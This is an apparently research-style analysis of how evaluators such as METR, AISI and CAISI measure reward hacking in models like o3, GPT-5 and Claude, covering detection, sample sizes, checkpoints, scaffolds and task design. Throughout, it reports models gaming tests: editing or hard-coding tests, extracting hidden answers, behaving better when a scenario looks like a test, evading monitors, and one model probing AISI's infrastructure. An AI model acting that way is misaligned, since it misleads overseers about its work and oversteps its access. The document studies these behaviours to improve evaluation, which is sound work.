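If released o3 cheats less than the late checkpoint, safety training may have made the model less inclined to cheat, which would lower the true rate *p* everywhere. It may instead have taught the model when not to cheat, which might lower *p* only in situations that look like tests, so an outside evaluator's figure could understate cheating elsewhere. Safety training could also teach the model to cheat in ways that are harder to notice, which would lower *s*, the share of hacks that the detector catches.

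METR warned about this last possibility in its post on o3. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating during training discourages cheating to some extent, but it also rewards any cheating that the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring code and then fixing them. It also warns that if blatant reward hacking disappeared, evaluators would need to look more carefully before concluding that the problem was gone.

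Some evidence suggests that o3 partly hides its tendency to cheat. The released model sometimes remarks that a scenario looks like a test of alignment, and OpenAI and Apollo found that such remarks influenced how often it misbehaved. The author expected the same in the toy environment, because o3 often reasoned explicitly about being evaluated when it declined the hint. The author had not yet run the experiment that could confirm this.

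Another, more optimistic participant argued that OpenAI probably hadn't trained o3 on puzzles like the odd-number task, so its better behaviour there suggested that safety training had mostly worked for the right reasons. The post's author replied that o3 still hacks in ordinary use and partly adjusts its behaviour to tests, and concluded that safety training had "definitely not completely undone" the drive toward reward. METR's examples from the released model support that conclusion, but they don't show how much of the drop in the toy environment was a real improvement. The author calls this the biggest open question.

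If much of the released model's improvement appears only when something suggests a test, a pre-release checkpoint's cheating rate would overestimate how often the released model cheats in tests. But it could be closer to how often that model cheats when nothing suggests a test. An evaluator would need data from real use to find out.

### Were the tested checkpoints "nearly identical"?

OpenAI said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models, while the former employee, as reported by The Decoder, considered testing them bad practice. Both can be right, because testing a checkpoint can still give the right answer most of the time, particularly if the company stops the main training before testing begins. The employee's objection is strongest when nobody outside the company can tell whether the main training had stopped by then.

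Tests of o3 give each side some support. Record falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7% after safety training, so testing a model before that training can give very misleading results. But the higher figure comes from a checkpoint with no safety training, and there is no sign that OpenAI gave outside evaluators anything so unfinished. The near-final checkpoint of o3-mini is probably closer to what OpenAI had in mind. METR's footnote supports OpenAI's view on reward hacking by o3, but the support is limited because the footnote gives no figures.

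To answer this for a particular model, it would help to know what training took place after the developer saved the checkpoint, including whether it involved scored tasks or safety training. A description of the checkpoint and the released model as "nearly identical" could refer to their weights, benchmark scores or behaviour, and two models with similar benchmark scores could still cheat at different rates.

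The second is a set of runs from both versions on the same tasks, with the same scaffold, tool setup, budget and detector. Reward hacking is rare on most tasks, so detecting a difference can take many runs. If the checkpoint cheats in 0.7% of runs, an evaluator needs roughly 3,300 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance level. If it cheats in 20% of runs, about 80 runs of each version are enough. It therefore makes sense to use a small group of tasks on which the checkpoint cheats often but not always. The developer could run this comparison in a few days after finishing the model, even if the outside evaluator's access had ended by then.

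## What does a short testing period do to the measured rate?

A short testing period can affect a measured reward hacking rate in four ways. Fewer runs make the rate noisier but don't change its average. Reading fewer transcripts usually lowers the rate because some hacks go unnoticed, but it can raise the rate if the evaluator publishes a monitor's flags without checking them. Task flaws that nobody has had time to fix tend to raise the rate. Spending less time drawing out the model's abilities could raise or lower it. No published study appears to have measured the effect of testing time directly, so the size of these effects mostly has to be inferred from evaluations that also differed in other ways.

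### Fewer runs

On METR's graphics task, OpenAI reports that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs, while METR's June 2025 table lists 6 reward hacks in 24 runs. Both probably describe the same runs, since the total is the same and METR's table also covers the earlier version of o3. The counts may differ because METR's table includes failed attempts, whereas OpenAI counts only successful ones, or because METR also counts copying the grader's answer, which OpenAI may not have regarded as tampering with the scoring function. Neither OpenAI nor METR explains the difference.

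The extra hack raises the rate from 21% to 25%, but chance alone creates much more uncertainty than that. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. For *k* hacks in *n* runs, with *r* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

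[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 5 hacks in 24 runs, this gives about 9% to 40%. The more cautious exact binomial method gives 7% to 42%. Larger samples give much narrower ranges. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) detected cheating by GPT-5.4 in 67 of 475 runs on its cybersecurity tasks.

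| Model and tasks | Hacks / runs | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, graphics task, OpenAI's count | 5 / 24 | 21% | 9% to 40% |
| o3, graphics task, METR's count | 6 / 24 | 25% | 12% to 45% |
| GPT-5.4, AISI's cybersecurity tasks | 67 / 475 | 14.1% | 11.3% to 17.5% |
| o3, all HCAST tasks | 8 / 1,087 | 0.7% | 0.4% to 1.4% |

Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many runs.

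When an evaluator finds no hacks, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit on the true rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no hack in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, so a hundred runs without a hack are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. This assumes the detector catches every hack. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to about 6%.

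These calculations also assume that the evaluator keeps the same mix of tasks. All eight of o3's HCAST hacks came from two small groups of tasks. Six were in 18 runs of a family of steganography tasks, where o3 created a new kind of list with an extra attribute to store the encoded data. The other two were in six runs of a file recovery task, where it ignored a template written in C and used Python instead. An evaluator who dropped the steganography family to save time would have measured 2 hacks in 1,069 runs, or 0.2%. The interval for METR's full sample doesn't account for this, because dropping a family changes which rate the evaluator is measuring.

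An evaluator can run many attempts in parallel, so calendar time may not be the main limit on the number of runs. METR's table covers 1,215 runs of o3, which METR presumably collected within its 15 days of work on o3 and o4-mini. METR came under more sudden time pressure when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On November 12, 2025, eight days after first receiving access, it learned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint it was testing and that it should ideally run its evaluations again. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. The final report relies mainly on results collected after the warning. METR still checked 385 runs for reward hacking, although some of those runs may date from after the preliminary report.

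### Fewer transcripts read

Reading transcripts is harder to speed up. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an analysis of 6,390 transcripts from agent tests, and notes that a transcript can be as long as dozens of pages. One person spending only five minutes on each would need more than 13 working weeks to read that many.

A small random sample of transcripts can easily miss rare hacks. If 1% of runs contain a hack, there is a 60% chance that 50 randomly chosen transcripts contain none. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, warned that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. It also found that manual review could take too long to be practical.

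METR therefore used shortcuts to choose which o3 runs to read. On RE-Bench, it looked for implausibly high scores and read those runs. This doesn't work on HCAST, where many tasks are scored pass or fail and no score can exceed 1. There, METR had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the transcripts and report suspected hacks. Both methods raised many false alarms, which METR removed by hand.

To see how many hacks the monitor and the search for high scores each missed, METR compared them on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Together they found five hacks. Both found two of these, only the monitor found another two, and only the search found the fifth.

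Ecologists use a similar comparison, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate the size of an animal population from two incomplete counts. The monitor found four hacks in total and the search for high scores found three, two of which the monitor had also found. This suggests that the monitor catches about two thirds of hacks. If four hacks are two thirds of the total, there were six:

4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6

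This estimate implies that the two methods together missed one hack, but the sample is far too small for it to be reliable. If the search for high scores had missed just one of the two shared hacks, the estimate would have been 4 × 2 ÷ 1 = 8, even though the methods would still have found five hacks in total. The estimate also assumes that the methods miss hacks independently. Both could easily miss a subtle hack that doesn't improve the score, in which case the true number would be higher than the estimate.

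METR's evaluation of o3 is stronger evidence that evaluators miss hacks when they read only some of the runs. After finding high-scoring hacks in three RE-Bench task families, METR read every run in those families and found "far more examples", because many hacking attempts had failed and left no suspicious score. METR doesn't report how many it had found before the full reading, so the size of the effect is unknown. The three families account for 73 of the 128 RE-Bench runs in its table. Failed hacks in the other 55 could have gone unnoticed, so METR's 30.4% rate for the whole suite may be too low.

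If an evaluator saves time by skipping the human check on flagged runs, the measured rate goes up. METR's monitor flagged 27 of the 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as reward hacks. Without their review, METR would have reported a rate of 7.0% instead of 3.6%. The same monitor had caught 95% of known hacks by other models, so it probably missed few hacks of familiar kinds. That result is weaker evidence about new kinds, because the known examples were hacks METR had already found.

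Some flagged runs take longer to judge than others. METR found that a hack is sometimes easy to recognise because the model describes its strategy, but other cases require careful reading of the code and familiarity with the task. On one RE-Bench task, o3 often tried to read answers to programming problems that it wrongly believed were available. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behaviour, but said it was unclear whether trying to read nonexistent answers was cheating. An evaluator with little time could miss this ambiguity.

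Evaluators also need time to improve the detector. CAISI began with deliberately overzealous model reviewers, had people check what they flagged, and refined the instructions over repeated rounds. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task. CAISI also used disagreements between reviewers to find unclear rules. An evaluator that stops after the first round would have a detector that raises many false alarms, or would have to spend its remaining time checking them.

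Checking some unflagged runs would help estimate how many hacks the detector misses. METR and OpenAI did a small version of this with o3's private reasoning. METR wrote a classifier, which OpenAI ran on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then shared the 15 cases with the highest scores and 10 random cases from the rest. METR confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about reward hacking in the flagged cases. But ten random cases are too few to show that it missed little, because even if none of them contained reward hacking, up to about 26% of the unflagged cases could have.

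### Task flaws left in place

Leaving a loophole open in a task tends to raise the rate of successful hacks. To make its tasks robust to cheating, METR had tested them on people and AI agents, but newer models still found ways to cheat. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite, and on another task extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. A new model may be the first to find a particular loophole, and the evaluator then needs time to notice it, repair the task and run the model again.

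CAISI found several loopholes only when it went back through old evaluation logs with its transcript analysis tool. On its version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents must attack a server through a specified software vulnerability, several models had succeeded without using that vulnerability. GPT-4o, for instance, kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding. Much of this happened on certain tasks that more than one model had exploited. This suggests that repairing a few tasks could lower the measured rate for several models.

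Repairs may reduce attempts at cheating less than they reduce successful cheating. The scoring system for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, restores the original tests before grading, so editing them doesn't affect the score. CAISI still found all five models it examined editing test code, o4-mini in eight instances and the others in one or two tasks each. Across its benchmarks, CAISI also found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful cheating. An evaluator who counts only successful hacks will therefore probably see a larger drop after repairs than one who also counts failed attempts.

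A flawed task can also encourage cheating by making honest success impossible. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cybersecurity task that the institute had accidentally misconfigured so that no agent could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually triggered a security alert by writing and running code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This is only one case, and AISI doesn't report how the model behaved on a working version of the task. But if a hurried evaluator leaves broken tasks in its suite, it may record more cheating than it would have on tasks the model could solve.

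After its review, CAISI took coding evaluations offline and restricted internet access in cybersecurity evaluations. It also rewrote ambiguous instructions. For example, it had counted looking up Cybench solutions online as cheating but had never told models that they could not do so. Clearer rules could reduce cheating by models that follow them, and CAISI found that such rules also reduced false alarms from its transcript reviewers.

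### Less work on drawing out the model's abilities

With more elicitation, a model may solve more tasks honestly and so cheat less. But greater skill can also make cheating more successful. In CAISI's Cybench logs, only o3 and GPT-5 solved challenges by finding the answers online. GPT-5, the more capable of the two, did so three times and o3 did so once, but those counts are too small to establish a trend.

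AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating across the models it tested, and suggested that the details of each model's training matter more. But comparing different models can't show how better elicitation would change one model's cheating rate. METR did test a single model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on other scaffolds, but it compared them by how well the model performed and didn't give a cheating rate for each. It is still unknown whether better elicitation would raise or lower the measured rate.

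### Has lack of time changed a published finding?

Evaluators have acknowledged weaknesses in how they detect cheating, but they have rarely attributed them to short testing periods. In June 2025, METR said that its count of cheating by o3 might be a significant underestimate. It called its monitor crude and said it had done very little work to improve the prompt, but didn't say whether a deadline was the reason. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR attributes its difficulties to the amount of cheating. The model's estimated *time horizon*, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate, was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't suggest that a longer evaluation would have resolved this discrepancy.

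AISI makes the most direct link between time and cheating. It says that cheating creates extra verification work, and that pressure on outside evaluators "to move at pace" may make it difficult to do enough of that work. AISI is warning about what may happen if AI development continues to accelerate. It doesn't say that it had to leave any of its own cheating results unverified.

Staffing can also limit testing time, as it presumably did in METR's one-day evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that limited capacity may cause METR to delay measuring public models or to skip some releases.

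Evaluators have sometimes found cheating, or the flaws behind it, well after the original tests, as CAISI did when it searched old logs. Users of SWE-bench Verified later discovered a loophole that let agents look up future code in a repository's history, and others could then reassess earlier leaderboard results because the transcripts were public. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to hack or wrongly scored, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. METR also added new tasks and changed its testing software, so the new estimates don't isolate the effect of the repairs. They are estimates of capability, and METR did not present them as corrections to reward hacking rates.

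The published reward hacking rate for o3 may have been revised upward. OpenAI's system card reports reward hacking in roughly 1% of all attempts, whereas the HCAST and RE-Bench totals in METR's June table add up to 47 hacks in 1,215 runs, or 3.9%. METR may have found more hacks by reading further after OpenAI wrote its summary. But the 1% figure may cover a third set of tasks, the short software tasks that METR uses in its time horizon estimates, and many easy runs would lower the overall rate. To tell these explanations apart, METR would need to publish which runs it counted in April and when it identified each hack.

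## How much does the scaffold change the rate?

Two experiments come closest to isolating the scaffold's effect on reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) moved two models from their native scaffolds to a shared one, and neither model's rate clearly changed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) replaced a minimal scaffold with a fuller one, and most models cheated more. Neither compared a native scaffold with METR's own loop, the comparison most relevant to METR's published rates.

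### What a native scaffold adds

A bare loop, such as Inspect's basic agent or METR's ReAct, does little more than pass messages between the model and its tools. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes how ReAct and Triframe, METR's other main scaffold, differ from the two best-known native scaffolds. Some of these scaffolds use *subagents*, separate instances of a model that each work on part of the job.

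| Scaffold | How it chooses the next action | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model acts, sees the result and acts again | Very little |
| Triframe | One subagent advises, several propose actions and several rate them; only the top-rated action runs | A comparison of options before every step |
| Codex | A simple loop, as in ReAct | A better file editor, long standing prompts, to-do lists |
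| Claude Code | A simple loop that can start subagents | Subagents that search code or plan, long standing prompts, to-do lists |

OpenAI and Anthropic have also optimised these products for their own models, whereas METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe for any one model family.

Each addition could raise or lower the rate. A scaffold that keeps a model working for longer gives it more chances to cheat, and much of the extra time probably goes to runs that are going badly. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks, the median failed run used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many completion tokens as the median solved run. A struggling model may turn to a shortcut, but with more time it may also find an honest solution. *EvilGenie* mentions both possibilities when discussing its ten-minute limit.

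Zhong and colleagues found a similar double effect when they let models submit several times and told them after each attempt which tests had failed. On average, the pass rate on ordinary software tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but the cheating rate on impossible versions of those tasks also rose, from 33% to 38%. *EvilGenie* suggests a similar explanation for hacking by Claude, which tends to make many small edits and so gets repeated test failures.

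A scaffold can also let the model report a flawed task instead of cheating. In another of Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the scaffold ended the run when the model made such a report. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Native scaffolds are normally used by a person who could receive such a report. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often finished a run by addressing a user who wasn't there, for example by offering to commit its changes. An unattended test in a native scaffold may therefore still produce a different cheating rate from ordinary use.

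A model that remembers earlier tasks can reuse a hack it found in them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play series of text games with a planted hack, keeping the earlier games in context. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to discover the hack, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. Two other models never hacked in this setup. Each of the three models that hacked played only 20 series, and each series was made up of separate games rather than one long job. Still, the result suggests that a scaffold with a longer memory could lead a model to repeat a hack many times after finding it once.

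Native scaffolds may also use *compaction*, which keeps the important parts of a long run when the full record would take up too much space. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performed better on long cybersecurity exercises with compaction, but this example doesn't show how compaction affects reward hacking. A compacted record might preserve a loophole or lose a rule that the model read at the start.

The effect of standing prompts is just as hard to predict. METR saw Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code make a four-step plan, realise at the last step that its solution was poor, and submit it anyway. METR thought the model might be reluctant to uncheck items on its list. The same tendency might also lead a model to take shortcuts, although this case wasn't cheating.

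Prasad and colleagues tested a related habit, keeping a log. In a preliminary trial, telling agents to log their experiments reduced cheating from two of three runs to none. On the main benchmark, agents already kept a log, and in some runs they were also asked to judge whether each experiment was valid. About 56% of the runs with at least one logged experiment contained a hack, with or without this request.

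The scaffold can also change the measured rate without changing the model's inclination to cheat. A detector that reads only the main transcript may miss cheating by a subagent. Technical faults can also lower the rate, because an agent that does nothing can't hack. When Prasad and colleagues ran Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold, the model logged no experiments in 99 of 178 runs. They couldn't tell whether the model had made little effort or its provider had returned empty or truncated responses. Kimi's hacking rate was 20.8% across all runs but 46.8% across those with at least one logged experiment.

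### Codex and Claude Code against a shared scaffold

In BAITBENCH, an agent gets a table of synthetic data and must write a program that predicts one column from the others. The agent edits a single file, scores its predictions on a public test set with a program it is not allowed to change, and repeats until its time runs out. Each task contains a shortcut that improves the public score but fails on a hidden test set.

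In the entity-overlap task, each row comes from an "entity", such as a user or a device, and the same entities appear in the training data and the public test set. The value to predict is

*y* = *β*ᵀ*x* + *b* + noise

where *x* is the row's 50 features, *β*ᵀ*x* is a weighted sum of them that an agent can learn, and *b* is an offset specific to the entity. The features contain no information about *b*, but an agent can recover most of it by averaging the training values for that entity. This works very well on the public test set and fails on the held-out set, which contains only new entities.

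In the near-duplicate task, which has no entity labels, every row in the public test set has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target value, so an agent can find the copies and reuse that value. In the no-signal task, the labels are random coin flips, so no honest method can reliably beat 50% accuracy. An agent can do better only by fitting its program to the labels in the public test set.

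Prasad and colleagues ran each of seven agents 180 times, covering the three tasks, three dataset sizes, ten generated variants of each dataset, and prompts with and without a rule against such shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 ran in Codex. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran in OpenCode. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged each run from the submitted code, the log of the agent's steps, and the scores on both test sets. On average, they classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, but the rate varied widely between tasks and models.

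The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People labelled 31 runs, chosen to include many difficult ones. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 usable cases. GLM-5.2, whose model family was not among the agents, gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%.

The definition of reward hacking is broad, which helps explain why the rate is so much higher than METR's. The judges count a submission as a hack even if ordinary optimisation led the agent to rely on the planted pattern. Averaging the training values for an entity is a normal thing for a data scientist to try, and half of the runs had no rule against it. But the agents were often aware of the problem. In 404 of the 681 runs that both judges called hacks, the agent identified the shortcut in its own writing or questioned whether the method was valid.

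To test the scaffold's effect, Prasad and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 in OpenCode. They matched each new run to a native run with the same task, dataset size, prompt and random seed, and used GLM-5.2 as the judge.

| Model | Native scaffold | OpenCode | Matched runs | Balanced change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.9% (Codex) | 58.0% | 112 | +4.7 points | −3.8 to +13.2 |
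| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% (Claude Code) | 67.0% | 97 | −4.2 points | −11.4 to +3.3 |

The balanced change weights the 18 combinations of task, dataset size and prompt equally, so that a combination with many matched runs doesn't dominate. The intervals come from a Bayesian model, under which each has a 95% chance of containing the true change. Both intervals include zero.

The test does not rule out moderate effects. GPT-5.4 could hack up to about 13 percentage points more often in OpenCode than in Codex, and Sonnet 4.6 could hack up to about 11 points less often in OpenCode than in Claude Code. Prasad and colleagues estimate a 99.1% chance that the effect is smaller than 15 points in either direction for GPT-5.4, and a 99.8% chance for Sonnet 4.6. A 13-point rise would increase GPT-5.4's rate by about a quarter, so it is very unlikely that changing the scaffold doubled or halved either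 model's average rate on these tasks.

This result is harder to apply to a suite where hacking is rare, since an increase of one percentage point would double a rate of 1%. If the scaffold multiplies the odds of hacking by the same factor in every suite, the upper end of GPT-5.4's interval would raise a 1% rate to about 1.7%, and the lower end of Sonnet 4.6's would reduce it to about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, because a scaffold could affect rare hacks quite differently from common ones.

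The scaffold's effects on different tasks could also cancel out in the average. Sonnet 4.6 hacked in over 90% of its native runs on two of the three tasks, which left OpenCode little room to raise its rate there.

### A minimal scaffold against a fuller one

ImpossibleBench changes the unit tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. A "one-off" version changes the expected result of one test, while a "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that demands a different result. The model must follow the instructions even if the tests fail, so if its code passes, it has cheated. Zhong and colleagues built 349 tasks of each kind from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, which contains programming-contest problems.

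This lets Zhong and colleagues measure cheating just by running the tests. For SWE-bench, they removed any changed test that the original solution or an empty one could pass. They couldn't make the same check for LiveCodeBench because it had no standard solutions.

They wrote their own minimal and full scaffolds instead of using native products. On the SWE-bench tasks, the minimal scaffold runs the model's output as commands, while the full one adds separate tools for Python, thinking and editing text. Both allow 50 turns. The scaffolds differ more on LiveCodeBench. The minimal one gives the model the problem, the tests and up to 10 turns to submit solutions, but no tools. The full one provides files, tools and 25 turns.

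Zhong and colleagues found that fuller scaffolds led to more cheating on the SWE-bench tasks. With the full scaffold, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting tasks and o3 on 49%. They show the matching rates for the minimal scaffold only in charts and give no figure for the increase in the text.

The results were less clear on LiveCodeBench. Most models cheated more with the full scaffold, even where they solved fewer of the original problems, but o3 was the main exception. With the minimal scaffold, GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks, or about 3 of 103. *EvilGenie* gives approximate full-scaffold rates from one of the charts, about 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4, but doesn't say which version of the tasks they are for. GPT-5 may therefore be another exception, but a difference of three tasks is too small to show this.

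The SWE-bench comparison is the better test of the scaffold because both versions let the model run commands for the same number of turns. On LiveCodeBench, the full scaffold also changed the tool setup and gave the model more turns. Tool access can itself affect the rate, since a model with no tools cannot edit a test file.

Greater skill may explain part of the increase. ImpossibleBench counts only successful cheating, and the full scaffold also improved performance on the original SWE-bench tasks. If the scaffold made the models better programmers, more of their attempts to cheat would succeed, even if they tried no more often.

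Zhong and colleagues also suspect that models are more inclined to cheat in scaffolds with tools because developers mostly train them in similar setups. If so, a model might cheat most in its native scaffold. BAITBENCH gives this little support. GPT-5.4 cheated slightly less in its native scaffold than in OpenCode and Sonnet 4.6 slightly more, but both differences could be due to chance. OpenCode also provides tools, though, so it may be similar enough to the training setup to trigger the same tendency to cheat.

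### Do the two experiments conflict?

The results are probably compatible, but this is an inference because neither team tested the other's comparison. Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode are all full coding scaffolds. Adding tools to a minimal scaffold could raise the rate of successful cheating, while swapping one well-equipped scaffold for another might change it little.

The experiments also tested different generations of models on different kinds of tasks. No model can honestly pass ImpossibleBench's altered tests, whereas two of BAITBENCH's three tasks have a legitimate solution and a tempting shortcut. A hack in BAITBENCH often takes only a few lines of code, so a better scaffold may help less with it than with a hack that requires searching a large code repository. Running BAITBENCH in a minimal scaffold would show whether the size of the change in scaffold explains the different results.

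It is also unclear where outside evaluators' scaffolds fall between "minimal" and "full". *EvilGenie* used a bare loop, Inspect's basic agent, but gave it a command line, Python and a text editor, much like the tools in ImpossibleBench's full scaffold. If an outside evaluator's loop has tools like these, ImpossibleBench gives little reason to expect the loop's cheating rate to differ much from a native scaffold's. The remaining differences would be features such as standing prompts, subagents and context management, which ImpossibleBench did not test separately.

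### Why EvilGenie does not settle the question

*EvilGenie* has results from both kinds of scaffold. In Codex, GPT-5 hard-coded answers on 1 of the 145 clear problems and 4 of the 9 ambiguous ones. In Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 3 clear problems and 3 ambiguous ones. Both models also ran in Inspect's basic agent, but *EvilGenie* warns that those results are not directly comparable with the ones from Codex and Claude Code.

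Several things besides the scaffold differed between the native and Inspect runs. GPT-5 used medium reasoning effort in Codex and high effort in Inspect. The test script stopped at the first failure in the native runs but allowed up to three failures in Inspect, so the model could learn more from each attempt. One problem was classed as ambiguous in the native runs and unambiguous in Inspect, and another was classed the opposite way.

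Detection differed too. In the native runs, a person reviewed any solution flagged by one of five model judges, the hidden tests, or a check for edited test files. The Inspect runs used a single model judge and ignored the hidden tests. Extra reasoning might help a model solve a problem honestly, and hacks could go undetected with fewer checks, so the scaffold could have an effect even if the rates were identical.

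According to an appendix, GPT-5 hacked at similar rates in Codex and Inspect. Sonnet 4 hacked more in Inspect on the ambiguous problems, but at a similar rate on the clear ones. There were only nine ambiguous problems, so one extra hack raises the rate on them by 11 percentage points. These results are weak evidence against a very large scaffold effect, and they can't show whether there is a moderate one.

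### Evidence from tests of capability

Researchers have studied how scaffolds affect success far more than how they affect cheating. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, compared two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, although the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study by Starace that found larger differences, up to 28 points between scaffolds for a single model, on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants.

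A model can behave differently in two scaffolds even when its success rates are similar. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on chains of coding requests in a bare scaffold and in three fuller ones, including Codex. No fuller scaffold clearly raised any model's pass rate, but GLM-5.3-Flash broke protected tests in 36% to 62% of chains in the fuller scaffolds, compared with 26% in the bare one. Breaking a test is usually a mistake rather than a hack. Even so, this shows that a scaffold can change one model's unwanted behaviour much more than another's, which would make it risky to apply the same scaffold correction to every model.

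OpenAI's May 2026 guidance treats propensity tests as an open problem and calls for more work on how scaffolds affect them, partly because scaffolds built for longer tasks may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour that evaluators need to watch for.

METR ran the scaffold comparison most relevant to its own figures, but measured only capability. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex, and estimated each model's time horizon. To see how much chance mattered, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the estimates. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what chance alone would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours METR's scaffold but is not statistically significant.

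METR also checked whether Claude Code needed more tokens. Raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary estimate for Opus 4.5. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major advantage for the native scaffolds either. METR cautions that its versions of Codex and Claude Code are still rough, and that people normally use these products interactively.

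METR also used a model to scan the new Claude Code and Codex runs for cheating and reviewed the flagged transcripts by hand, but it did not publish a cheating rate for either scaffold. Comparing those rates with the same models' rates in ReAct and Triframe would give the first direct estimate of how much METR's choice of scaffold affects the cheating it reports.

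## How much do tools, visible scoring code, prompts and budgets change the rate?

The wording of a task can greatly change the rate. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on one set of impossible coding problems, yet telling o3 not to cheat on another task made almost no difference. Hiding tests or blocking access to published answers prevents many hacks from succeeding, but models often still try them. More reasoning seems to raise the rate slightly.

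### Why o3's rate was 43 times higher on RE-Bench

METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may also have made o3 more likely to try. But METR adds that RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and that it used different scaffolding for them.

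These factors all differ between the two suites, so we can't tell from the ratio how much each one matters. Detection differed too, since METR used a model to flag suspicious HCAST runs. If that model caught only about two thirds of hacks, as METR's small comparison suggests, o3's true HCAST rate was about 1.1%, and the RE-Bench rate was about 28 times higher. Imperfect detection could explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

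Chance doesn't explain the gap between the two benchmarks either. METR counted 39 hacks in 128 RE-Bench runs and 8 in 1,087 HCAST runs, so the unrounded RE-Bench rate is about 41 times the HCAST rate. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio is roughly 20 to 87. The ratio depends more on the choice of tasks. Six of the eight HCAST hacks came from the steganography tasks, and without those tasks the ratio would be about 160.

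Visible scoring code doesn't always lead to hacking. METR says the scoring function is generally visible in RE-Bench tasks, but it found high-scoring hacks in only three task families, perhaps because the other scoring functions were harder to exploit.

BAITBENCH, where agents could use a planted shortcut to improve their scores, provides some separate evidence that difficulty matters. Prasad and colleagues found hacking in 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data, but only 47.9% with 100,000. They think larger datasets made the honest pattern easier to learn. The rate didn't fall this way on the entity-overlap task, where the shortcut remained the easiest route to a high score. Difficulty may therefore have contributed to the RE-Bench result, though the change in BAITBENCH was far smaller than 43-fold.

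ImpossibleBench has a similar unexplained difference. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the benchmark's one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of its one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Here too, the two sets of tasks used different scaffolds and tools.

### What happens when evaluators hide or lock the tests?

In a cleaner experiment, Zhong and colleagues changed only the agents' access to the tests on ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks. By default, agents could read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, which can be solved without cheating.

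The near-zero rate partly follows from the benchmark's design, since a model can hardly pass a contradictory test it cannot see. The result shows that hiding the tests blocks this kind of hack, but not that the models became less prone to cheating or would avoid other loopholes.

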